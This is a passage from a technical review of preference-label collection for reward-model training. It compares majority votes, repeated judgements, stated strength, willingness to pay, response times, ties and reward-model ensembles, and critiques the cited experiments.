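Someone with only the majority labels may not be able to correct the inflation. Cheng and colleagues prove that, if the link function is unknown, weights of any other size can produce the same majority labels. Even if the link is known to be logistic, the size becomes harder to estimate as more votes go into each label.

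Majority voting also wastes judgements. With normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to $1/m$ when all $m$ labels per example are used, but only $1/\sqrt m$ when they are reduced to a majority label. Cheng and colleagues explain that an example helps determine the direction only if its label could plausibly have gone either way. With many voters, the majority label is nearly certain unless the choice probability is within about $1/\sqrt m$ of one half, and only about one example in $\sqrt m$ is that close. Leaving constants aside, a majority label from nine votes reduces the variance about as much as three separate labels would.

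The loss from majority voting depends on how common near-ties are. It is almost nothing if most pairs have choice probabilities close to 50%. If near-ties are very rare, adding voters can make the estimates less stable, because the majority labels become almost perfectly separable and the best-fitting weights grow towards infinity.

### When the assumed link is wrong

Cheng and colleagues also find an advantage of majority voting. Suppose the model assumes a logistic link but people's choices follow another curve. If all labels go into training, the variance of the estimated direction has the form

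$$\frac{E+V/m}{n},$$

where $E$ comes from the mismatch between the two curves and $V$ from the randomness of individual answers. Adding labels to the same examples reduces only the second part. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, so with enough votes per example majority voting gives the better estimate. The researchers suggest that this may justify cleaning labels when the labeling process is hard to model.

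However, they hold the number of examples fixed. A fixed budget of $B$ judgements gives $n=B/m$ pairs with $m$ labels each, so the variance with all labels becomes $(mE+V)/B$. This has the same form as the variance of an average over pairs and is again smallest at one label per pair. With majority labels, the variance grows roughly like $\sqrt m/B$. A wrong link may therefore justify taking the majority of votes one already has, but it doesn't justify collecting more votes per pair.

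### Tests on images

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images. In the first dataset, 39 online workers had classified each of 108 photographs as one of two similar species of blue bird. The researchers described each image by 25 features from a neural network and trained classifiers with between 1 and 35 labels per image. They measured calibration error as the difference in log-odds between the predicted probability and the workers' vote share. For preference data, this difference would be the error in the reward gap. Training on all labels gave lower classification and calibration errors than training on majority votes.

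The other real dataset has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and the two methods performed about the same on the full dataset. On the 441 images where at most 90% of labelers agreed, the classifier trained on all labels improved more as the researchers added labelers. For preference data, this suggests that keeping the votes matters most for pairs on which labelers disagree, which HelpSteer2's filters tended to remove.

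In a third test, the researchers generated artificial labels with a neural network whose accuracy they could adjust. Training on every label beat majority voting and two established methods that estimate workers' reliability. Those two methods did better when they produced soft labels than when they produced hard ones. But the artificial labels followed the kind of model that the researchers fitted, so the test favoured training on every label.

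These tests compare ways of using votes on a given set of images, so they don't show whether it is better to collect many labels for each of a few images or one label for each of many images.

### Careless workers in singly labelled data

One argument for repeated labels is that they expose careless workers. Cheng and colleagues show that a classifier can use all labels efficiently if each worker's reliability is known accurately enough. Their model, like that of Shejole and colleagues, multiplies the reward gap by the worker's reliability before applying the logistic function. The proof assumes that every worker labels every example, which never happens in a dataset with one judgement per pair.

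Even when workers judge different pairs, a developer can estimate their reliability by assuming that they share a reward function. Suppose a reward model trained on everyone's choices predicts a gap of 2 for each of 100 pairs that one worker has judged. A worker with a reliability of 1 should pick the favoured response in 88% of them, and a worker with a reliability of 0.5 in 73%. With 100 judgements, the standard error of the estimated reliability is between 0.11 and 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish these two workers. The developer can then retrain the reward model with the estimated reliabilities and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

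For nearly tied pairs, the information in a judgement is proportional to the square of the worker's reliability. Four judgements from a worker who is half as reliable as another give about as much information as one from the more reliable worker, so estimating reliability can be useful even if nobody is clicking at random.

This method needs workers to receive similar mixtures of pairs. If one worker judges only medical answers and no one else judges any, low reliability and small reward gaps between those answers produce the same choices. The method also treats a careful worker with unusual tastes as unreliable. Repeating some pairs would help distinguish that worker from a careless one, who would often change their answers instead of mostly repeating them.

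### Fifty thousand pairs once or five thousand pairs ten times

The most direct experiment on preference data is in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), where Li, Li and colleagues trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer one response to another. They compared training on 50,000 pairs judged once with training on 5,000 pairs judged ten times. They tested the models on 1,000 other pairs, each judged ten times, using the share of judgements that favoured a response as the correct answer.

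For the repeated data, they used supervised training, in which the model learns to write the observed share. For the single judgements, they used reinforcement learning. If the model predicted a probability $q$ and the recorded choice was $y$, either 0 or 1, it received the reward

$$1-(q-y)^2.$$

This is called the Brier reward. Like the log loss, it is best on average when the prediction equals the true choice probability. The researchers also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes much more.

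The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted shares:

| Data and training method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs judged ten times, supervised | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 50,000 pairs judged once, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 pairs judged once, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Original model, confidence rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |

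With the Brier reward, single judgements gave clearly lower errors than repeated ones on both models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of prompts. But switching to the logarithmic reward raised the error by 0.017 on Gemma and 0.030 on Qwen, about as much as the difference between the two datasets. With this reward, single judgements did worse than repeated ones on Qwen.

The last row also suggests that the supervised training was a weak comparison. Its results come from rescaling the original model's confidence with a single number fitted on separate data. On Gemma, this correction beat supervised training on 50,000 judgements.

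To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs judged ten times. This improved on the original model, but agreement with the majority and calibration were both worse than after training on 50,000 pairs judged once each. The result considerably strengthens the case for more pairs. However, they tested only one model, and ten times as many pairs also means ten times as many training steps if each run goes through its data once.

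The judgements came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. For each judgement, it was given one of seven personas at random, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concision or an everyday user. Seven personas played by one model may be much easier to predict than a human population.

On 1,000 pairs that three people had judged, Gemma agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time after training on single judgements with the Brier reward, and 72.5% of the time after supervised training with written reasoning. For Qwen, the figures were 73.0% and 71.9%. The advantage of single judgements is small, and the test covers only which response wins.

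None of the models estimated individual choice probabilities very precisely. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points. Part of this error is noise in the test data, where each probability is estimated from only ten judgements, but that noise adds at most 0.025 to the mean squared error.

### Why studies of ratings per item disagree

Researchers who compare AI systems face the same choice when they plan human ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied it for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every system's translation of each of 181 documents.

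The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings. They measured stability by how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another. For the same number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

The raters' agreement helps explain this. On single documents, two English–Chinese raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings. Averaging each rater's scores over all the documents the two shared raised the correlation to 0.85. Much of the disagreement on individual documents cancelled out, as the formula for an average predicts.

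Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend nearly the opposite. They fitted simulations to real datasets, including one in which each of 107,620 comments had toxicity ratings from five people. They then simulated two models, one matching the human ratings more closely than the other, and asked how many ratings were needed to detect the difference. They found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting up to 100 per item could be worthwhile.

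The two studies estimate different quantities. Riley and colleagues average quality scores, so a harsh rating of one document and a generous rating of another cancel out. Homan and colleagues mostly measure how far a model's answer is from the average human rating of each item. These distances are never negative, so errors in the human average don't cancel.

Suppose one model always predicts the true average rating, another is always off by 0.1, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one rating per item, the second model appears only 0.013 further from the average of each item's ratings than the first. This difference grows to 0.039 with ten ratings per item and 0.076 with a hundred. Under a fixed budget, collecting a hundred ratings per item leaves only a hundredth as many items, but the difference is still about 1.6 times as large relative to its standard error as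 with one rating per item.

Whether more items or more ratings per item is better can depend on the measure. Homan and colleagues found that more items are better when the measure only counts wins, meaning the items on which each model is closer to the human average. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined eight measures on three datasets. At the smallest budgets that gave a significant result, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100. For the measure that counts wins, it was 100 on two datasets and 4 on the third, so the exception that Homan and colleagues found may not be general.

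Pandita and colleagues also accounted for the fact that the same person usually rates many items. If $R$ labelers share the work equally and their personal leanings have variance $r^2$, an average over pairs has an extra variance of about $r^2/R$, which more pairs from the same people can't reduce. With ten labelers whose leanings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error can't fall below about 1.6 points, however many pairs they judge. In one of their tests on toxic comments, accounting for who gave each rating raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500. Adding pairs therefore helps much less if a handful of people judge them all.

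Training a reward model resembles averaging more than it resembles measuring distances. If $d$ is the model's reward gap in favour of A, and $y$ is 1 when the labeler picks A and 0 otherwise, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\log(1+e^d)-y\,d.$$

The label only multiplies the gap, so random label errors cancel across similar pairs. Homan and colleagues themselves cite a 2014 study by Lin, Mausam and Weld that recommends labelling more items once each for training data. But repeated labels are valuable for checking whether a reward model's probabilities are right for individual pairs, because that task resembles measuring distances.

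### What a small repeated subset adds

A developer can collect most judgements once and repeat a small, random part. Suppose the reward model predicts that A wins with probability $q$, and two labelers judge the pair independently, giving answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the true choice probability is $p$, the expected value of $(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$ is

$$(q-p)(q-p)=(q-p)^2.$$

Averaging this product over pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the predicted choice probabilities, although nobody knows the true probability of any pair. A single label can't do this, because $(q-y)^2$ also includes the randomness of the answer. Consider a reward model that predicts 73% for every pair:

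| | Every pair at 73% | Half at 96%, half at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $(q-y)^2$ from single labels | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Average of $(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$ | 0 | 0.053 |
| Standard error of this average with 500 pairs | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The model would pass an ordinary calibration test in both cases. A second judgement on each of 500 pairs, using 1% of a budget of 50,000, would clearly reveal the error in the second case. It would also show how much a better model could improve, because half the rate at which the two labelers disagree estimates the lowest average of $(q-y)^2$ that any model can reach. This minimum is 0.144 in the mixed case, so the model's 0.197 could be improved. In the other case, the model has already reached the minimum.

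More than two labels per pair can be worth buying for this purpose. If the model's probabilities are correct and every pair has a choice probability of 73%, a test that uses 1,000 judgements has a standard error of 0.0088 with two judgements per pair, 0.0044 with five and 0.0029 with ten. But ten per pair leaves only 100 pairs, too few to check medical, coding and writing prompts separately.

The developer has to pick the pairs at random and store each answer separately. Asking for another opinion only when the first answer looks doubtful would make people appear more divided than they are, and storing only the majority vote would discard the disagreement that the test relies on.

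## Experiments with other measures of preference strength

Repeating a comparison requires another judgement, so researchers have looked for signs of preference strength that take less work to collect. A labeler can say how much better the winner is, put a price on the difference or call the pair a tie. The labeling software can record how long the choice took. A developer can use estimates of strength from reward models already trained on single choices.

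### Asking how much better

The HelpSteer2 annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Wang and colleagues turned each pair's combined answer into a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 and compared three ways of training on it. With $d$ for the winner's reward minus the loser's, the losses are:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ |
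| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ |

The margin loss, which comes from the developers of Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses when people state a stronger preference. The scaled loss, which the paper introduces, gives strong preferences more weight without changing the required gap, as if each pair marked "much better" appeared three times in the dataset. However, these would be three copies of one person's judgment, whereas asking three people could have revealed disagreement.

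The two losses therefore treat reward gaps differently. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish 1,000 pairs, all with the same stated strength, and the same side wins 73% of them. The best-fitting gaps are:

| Stated strength | Plain | Scaled | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The scaled loss has no effect here because wins and losses have the same weight, which cancels out. It changes the estimate when one side's preferences are stronger than the other's. If seven people in ten strongly prefer A and three slightly prefer B, the scaled loss weights the votes 21 to 3 and gives an estimated gap of 1.95, compared with 0.85 under the plain loss.

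Wang and colleagues worry that the margin loss penalizes correct predictions. If people called the winner much better and the reward model scores it 1 point above the loser, the margin loss is 2.13. That is more than the plain loss for scoring the winner 1 point below the loser, which is 1.31. The scaled loss for the correct prediction is 0.94.

They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs with each loss and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They also repeated the comparison with a model that had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings:

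| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same, after training on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The ratings-trained model already scored 93.0 before it saw any preferences, so only the scaled loss improved it.

The scaled loss did best in both rows, but it beat the plain loss by only about one point. With this many prompts, chance could move a score by roughly half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to pick the best of several saved versions of each model, which makes small differences harder to trust. When they used the three losses in DPO, the language models had win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with margins of error near 3 points.

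RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so better score gaps may not be the reason for the gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss helps because it gives less weight to labels for slight preferences, where people make more mistakes. A developer could get the same benefit from any measure of how reliable a label is.

The researchers also chose the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Nothing in the annotators' answers implies that "much better" is worth exactly three times "slightly better". The written guidelines help annotators use the labels consistently. "Slightly better" is for differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" covers cases where one response is correct and the other isn't. The preference against dangerous medical advice would therefore score higher than one against a formatting slip, as Whitfill and Slocum would want, but never more than three times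 as high.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels for single responses instead, marking each as good, normal or bad. Its reward model predicts a probability for every rating on a scale, and each label specifies which part of the scale the response belongs in. The labels also help determine whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, which comparisons don't establish. Adding the labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size. When the average included RewardBench, which the researchers consider contaminated, three of the four model sizes did slightly worse with the labels.

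### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength in money because they wanted a scale on which 5 is five times as much as 1. They asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an earlier Anthropic dataset. The five labelers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6 to 10% longer, whereas judging the same pair a second time would roughly double the time.

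The reward model then learns to match the amount $w$:

$$\big(r(y')-r(y)-w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is what the labeler would pay to move from $y$ to $y'$. One record is enough for a finite gap, because the loss is lowest when the gap equals $w$. If several people name different amounts for similar pairs, the best gap is their average. Recall the population in which seven people in ten prefer B by 1 and the other three prefer A by 5. Their choices put B slightly ahead, but the average of their amounts would favour A by 0.8, which is correct if a unit means the same to everyone.

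Dollar amounts aren't directly comparable between labelers, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for a medical correction and $1 for a better style, while Ben would pay $1 and 10 cents. After the division, their preferences count equally. That is right if Ben is just more careful with money, but not if he cares less about both improvements. The method also goes wrong when labelers see different kinds of pairs. If Ana judged only medical answers and Ben judged only style, the division would remove the difference in how much the two kinds of improvement matter, which the amounts are meant to measure.

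The labelers did not actually pay the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments gave fairly similar results, but that research was about ordinary goods rather than chatbot answers. Each pair in the training data has an amount from only one labeler. On a small separate set that several people judged, agreement was about 67%.

The paper illustrates the labels with two randomly drawn examples. In the one with a high price, 6.34 after rescaling, the worse response is just "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error rather than something a language model wrote. The labeler was right to value the difference highly, but we can learn little from this example about how people price realistic mistakes.

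### Does willingness to pay beat single choices?

The first of Whitfill and Slocum's three training experiments is the closest to their theory. It used two models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge each model as a whole. Labelers chose the better response to each prompt, assigned an amount to each difference, and said which model they preferred overall. The researchers then used DPO and a version of it with the squared-error loss to set only the weight of one model in a mixture of the two.

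With three equally weighted labels, DPO in effect favours the model that wins on more prompts, while the squared-error version favours the one with the larger total. The total agreed with the overall preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, and the count of wins in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the total and the count disagreed, the total was right 44 times and the count 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either answer counts as right when the labeler has no overall preference.

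This is good evidence that the amounts contain information missing from three single choices. The size of the advantage is less clear, because the researchers tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising. They also didn't ask for repeated choices on the three prompts, so the experiment can't show whether Bradley-Terry gaps would have predicted the overall preference just as well.

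For the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum treated an existing reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs from UltraFeedback. The squared-error method received the exact gap between the two true rewards, while DPO received only its sign. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method, and the squared-error method reached a 50% higher average true reward. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. They conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as ordinal labels.

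The simulation labeled each pair by the sign of the true gap, so DPO learned from choices like those of the noiseless human described by Skalse and colleagues, which show only the order of the responses. Bradley-Terry labelers would pick the better response 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3, whereas the simulated labels always favor it at both gaps.

Drawing each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probability would have been a fairer test. DPO might have done better with such labels, because they contain information about preference strength, or worse, because many of them would favour the wrong response. The squared-error method also had perfect labels, whereas the amounts real people name are noisy. The experiment shows how much exact strengths help compared with exact order, but it gives little evidence about whether people should name prices or make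 more choices.

The third experiment used the real amounts. On held-out pairs, each method's implied rewards ranked the two responses as the labelers did in the following shares of cases:

| Measure | DPO | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
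| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predict, the squared-error method is less accurate than DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But both methods are close to chance overall, and the results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row becomes 50% for DPO and 65% for squared error. With a stronger one, it is 34% for both, which is worse than chance.

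On Arena-Hard, the squared-error model won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the DPO model won 3.8%. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so if each counts once, the models had about 30 and 19 wins. The difference is only around 1.5 standard errors.

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the rewards directly with held-out amounts. The mean squared error was 55.9% lower for the model trained on amounts than for the one trained on choices. This comparison makes sense only if the rewards and the amounts are in the same unit. Suppose two improvements are worth 1 and 2 to a labeler, and DPO gives them reward gaps of 3 and 6. The gaps are exactly proportional to the amounts, yet the mean squared error is 10, while predicting 0 for both would give 2.5.

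The researchers rescaled the amounts for training to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards, but they don't mention rescaling for the error comparison. Even with equal spreads, the comparison wouldn't be quite fair, because training on squared error makes a model shrink uncertain predictions towards the average and DPO doesn't. If both models' gaps had a correlation of 0.3 with the amounts, the squared-error model could still have a 35% lower error. This effect can explain a reduction of at most 50% if the spreads are equal, which would leave a little real signal, but it could explain the whole reduction if they aren't. Comparing the two correlations would show whether the squared-error model predicts the amounts better.

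Their remaining argument against Bradley-Terry, that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, doesn't work. Bradley-Terry makes an assumption only about the noise within a pair, so it could be exactly right even if every pair in the dataset had a gap of 1.

### Response time and agreement

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times might reveal preference strength without extra work from annotators. But response time also depends on how fast the annotator reads and how long the question is. In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within a stratum, a group of comparisons that should be alike in other respects, such as those by one annotator. They use only the order of the times and ignore the size of the differences.

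Suppose a stratum has $k$ comparisons, ranked from the fastest (presumably the strongest preference) to the slowest, and the reward model predicts gaps $d_1,\dots,d_k$ in favour of the chosen responses. The loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{d_j}}{e^{d_j}+\dots+e^{d_k}+1}.$$

This loss treats the comparisons like contestants in a race, with the fastest finishing first. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary last contestant with a gap of zero, which keeps the predicted gaps positive. With only one comparison in a stratum, the fraction becomes $e^{d}/(e^{d}+1)=\sigma(d)$ and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed records.

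If a reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for two comparisons, the ResponseRank loss is 0.72 when the larger gap belongs to the faster choice and 1.53 when it belongs to the slower one. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 either way. Multiplying both gaps by 10 brings the ResponseRank loss almost to zero in the first case. The ranking determines which gap should be larger, but not the unit or even the ratio between the two gaps. Many overlapping rankings would narrow down the ratios, much as repeated midpoints do in Debreu's approach.

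Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned preference strength. They draw random pairs of items and correlate the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps. A value of 1 means that predicted gaps are proportional to true gaps (up to a constant), and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about their size. The measure does not depend on the unit of reward or the order of the items, so a model that ranked everything backwards could still score 1. It therefore needs to accompany an accuracy figure. Computing it also requires true rewards, which only a simulation can supply.

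In their simulations, each reward model learned from 50 comparisons between items with 20 features. The researchers divided the comparisons among five imaginary annotators of different speeds and ran 100 trials:

| Simulated choices | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
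| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion noise | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so people choose faster when the gap between the options is larger. ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the data, depending on the setting, to match Bradley-Terry's results on the full dataset. The strata were essential, because when the researchers ranked all annotators' response times together, the distance correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below that of plain Bradley-Terry.

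In the Bradley-Terry columns, the predicted gaps had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones, even when the better item always won and nobody judged a pair twice. Because the labels had no noise, this information about strength came from fitting one smooth function to many overlapping comparisons. This suggests that the DPO baseline in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation also learned something about strength.

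All these simulated response times depend on the reward gap by construction. Real ones turned out to be much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with 30 random splits of the data:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank with random rankings | 47.7 |
| With response time | 47.2 |
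| With stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| With annotator agreement | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than random numbers. It correlated at only −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators, even within one annotator's work. It mostly measured reading, since it correlated at 0.47 with text length. MultiPref's recorded times also included rating several qualities and justifying the answers. A dataset that timed only the choice might give a better signal. The small gain from stated strength could easily be chance ($p=0.41$).

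Agreement gave a clear gain of 3 points and matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But the agreement score used all four judgements of each pair and the baseline used only one, so agreement needed about 2.8 times as many judgements to match the baseline. The result therefore doesn't show a saving for a developer who pays per judgement.

Agreement between annotators is a form of repeated choice in which different people make the choices. Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, so three clear votes for A and a slight vote for B give a score of $(3-0.5)/4=0.625$. They also turned these scores into soft labels for the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the direct way to use repeated choices. That raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, a difference well within chance variation. Ranking the pairs by agreement worked better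 than using the same scores as probabilities, perhaps because four votes are too few to estimate a probability well but enough to rank the pairs adequately.

Some of the benefit may not come from preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even random rankings raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%. The Bradley-Terry model had overfitted by its third pass through the data, and stopping after two passes gave 74.2%. However, random rankings lowered performance on RewardBench 2, so they can't explain the gain there.

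In a last set of experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and to merge into motorway traffic. The researchers ranked 4,000 training comparisons by the true difference in reward, a perfect signal that no human labeler could supply. On the traffic task, the agents' final reward rose from 11.6 to 12.1, and it was also higher at every level of added noise. The reward models for this task were almost equally accurate at picking the better clip, so more accurate estimates of how much better it was could explain the improvement. The robot results are too noisy to support much of a conclusion. For a simulated swimmer, the average final reward rose from 21 to 168, with a margin of error of about 200.

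### What a tie reveals

A tie gives direct evidence that the gap is small. To include ties in the model, suppose that people declare one whenever the difference they perceive, noise included, is smaller than a threshold $c$. Under logistic noise, the probability of a tie at a true gap of $d$ is then

$$\sigma(d+c)-\sigma(d-c).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, people would call 24% of evenly matched pairs ties, but only 5% of pairs with a gap of 3. The best-fitting gap is zero after a single tie but infinite after a single win. Christiano and colleagues also got an estimate of zero for a single tie, by recording it as half a win for each side.

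Many datasets leave out ties. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped them from both training and testing, though they made up about 26% of the annotations used from MultiPref, and suggest that later work could use them as a sign of small differences. Dropping ties exaggerates the gaps estimated from the remaining votes. If three people prefer A, one prefers B and six see no difference, the four decided votes give a log-odds gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 0.41.

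HelpSteer2 didn't let annotators declare a tie. Forcing a choice helps because annotators often have a consistent preference between responses they rated equally. Indifferent annotators who choose at random do no harm.

Preference labels become biased when indifferent annotators all break ties the same way. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. If a quarter of the pairs in a dataset are ties, and length has no bearing on the rest, the shorter response wins all the ties and half of the other pairs, or 62.5% in total. A reward model whose only input is length would learn a gap of 0.51 in favour of the shorter response, although three quarters of the labels have nothing to do with length. Because every annotator follows the same instruction, adding more annotators would make the bias look like a consensus.

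People may also choose out of habit, for example by picking whichever response they read last. The second response won 41.6% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and the first won 36.5%, with most of the difference coming from slight preferences. Wang and colleagues think that annotators may have favoured the response they saw later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings, which allow equal scores, show a similar lean towards the second response, so forcing annotators to choose is probably not the main cause.

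Ties are hard to compare across annotators, because each annotator has a different threshold for declaring one. One may call a pair a tie unless the difference is glaring, while another may never declare a tie. A developer can estimate each annotator's threshold from how often they declare ties, provided that the annotators judge similar mixtures of pairs.

### Strength borrowed from reward models

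*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, Part II (2024), estimates preference strength without further human input. It trains several reward models on the same preference data and, for each pair, averages the difference between their scores for the preferred and rejected responses. A large positive average means that the models predict the labelled preference with high confidence, while a negative average means that they predict the opposite and the label may be wrong.

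The ten models all learned from the same choices, so they should not be counted as ten independent voters. Suppose two isolated pairs have true choice probabilities of 51% and 99%, and the favoured response happened to win in each. Both pairs then have the same training record, a win for the favoured response. The models can give the two pairs different reward gaps only because the texts differ and other records or the models' earlier training suggest what people value. The models' random starting points and the order of the data contain no information about the labelers.

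The models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the earlier example, half of the longer responses added a useful explanation and half added only padding. If none of the ten models can distinguish the two, they will all give every pair a gap of about 1, which is wrong for every pair. Collecting a second judgement of each pair would reveal this error, but adding another model would not.

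An ensemble can still be worth the computing time because it makes better use of the existing preference data. Averaging reduces the random variation from a single training run, and disagreement between models shows where the data don't determine the gap. The ensemble also helps find labels that conflict with those of similar pairs.

Margin matching passes such estimates on to the language model. Training adjusts the model until the gap in its implied rewards equals a target margin:

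$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\text{margin}\right)^2.$$

This is the loss in Whitfill and Slocum's DPO experiments, where the margin was a labeler's amount. They note that Gao and colleagues had already used the same regression in a method called REBEL, with margins from a reward model trained on ordinary choices. Fisch and colleagues' remedy for DPO works in a similar way. A finite margin gives training a sensible place to stop, which a single recorded win doesn't. But if the reward model has learned a gap of 1 for both the explanations and the padding, the language model will learn the same gap, so margin matching can convey new information about preference strength only if that information is already in the reward model.

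### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Extra cost per pair | Unit | Comparable across people? | Checked against repeated choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated strength | One more click | Steps whose values the developer picks | Partly, with shared guidelines | Once, with ten people and 75 pairs |
| Willingness to pay | 6–10% more time, by labelers' own account | Money, rescaled for each labeler | Only if everyone's values have the same spread | No |
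| Response time | Almost none | None, only a ranking | No, so ranked within each annotator | Almost unrelated to agreement in MultiPref |
| Annotator agreement | Several more judgements | Share or weighted share of votes | Describes a group | Consists of repeated choices across people |
| Ties | None | Each person's threshold | Not without estimating thresholds | No |
| Ensembles and margin matching | Computing time | That of the reward models | Inherits the assumptions of the pooled data | Adds no human judgement |

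The check on stated preference strength had participants judge the same pairs again after three days. The results were in the expected direction, but the sample was tiny.

A developer could run a larger check with only 500 judgements, by having ten new people judge each of 25 pairs marked "slightly better" and 25 marked "much better". If the recorded winners took 65% of the new votes in the first group and 85% in the second, and the pairs within each group were alike, the gaps would be 0.62 and 1.73. The second is 2.8 times the first, close to the three-to-one weight in the scaled loss. The developer could also use these judgements to test willingness to pay, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because choices also depend on how easily people can see a difference.
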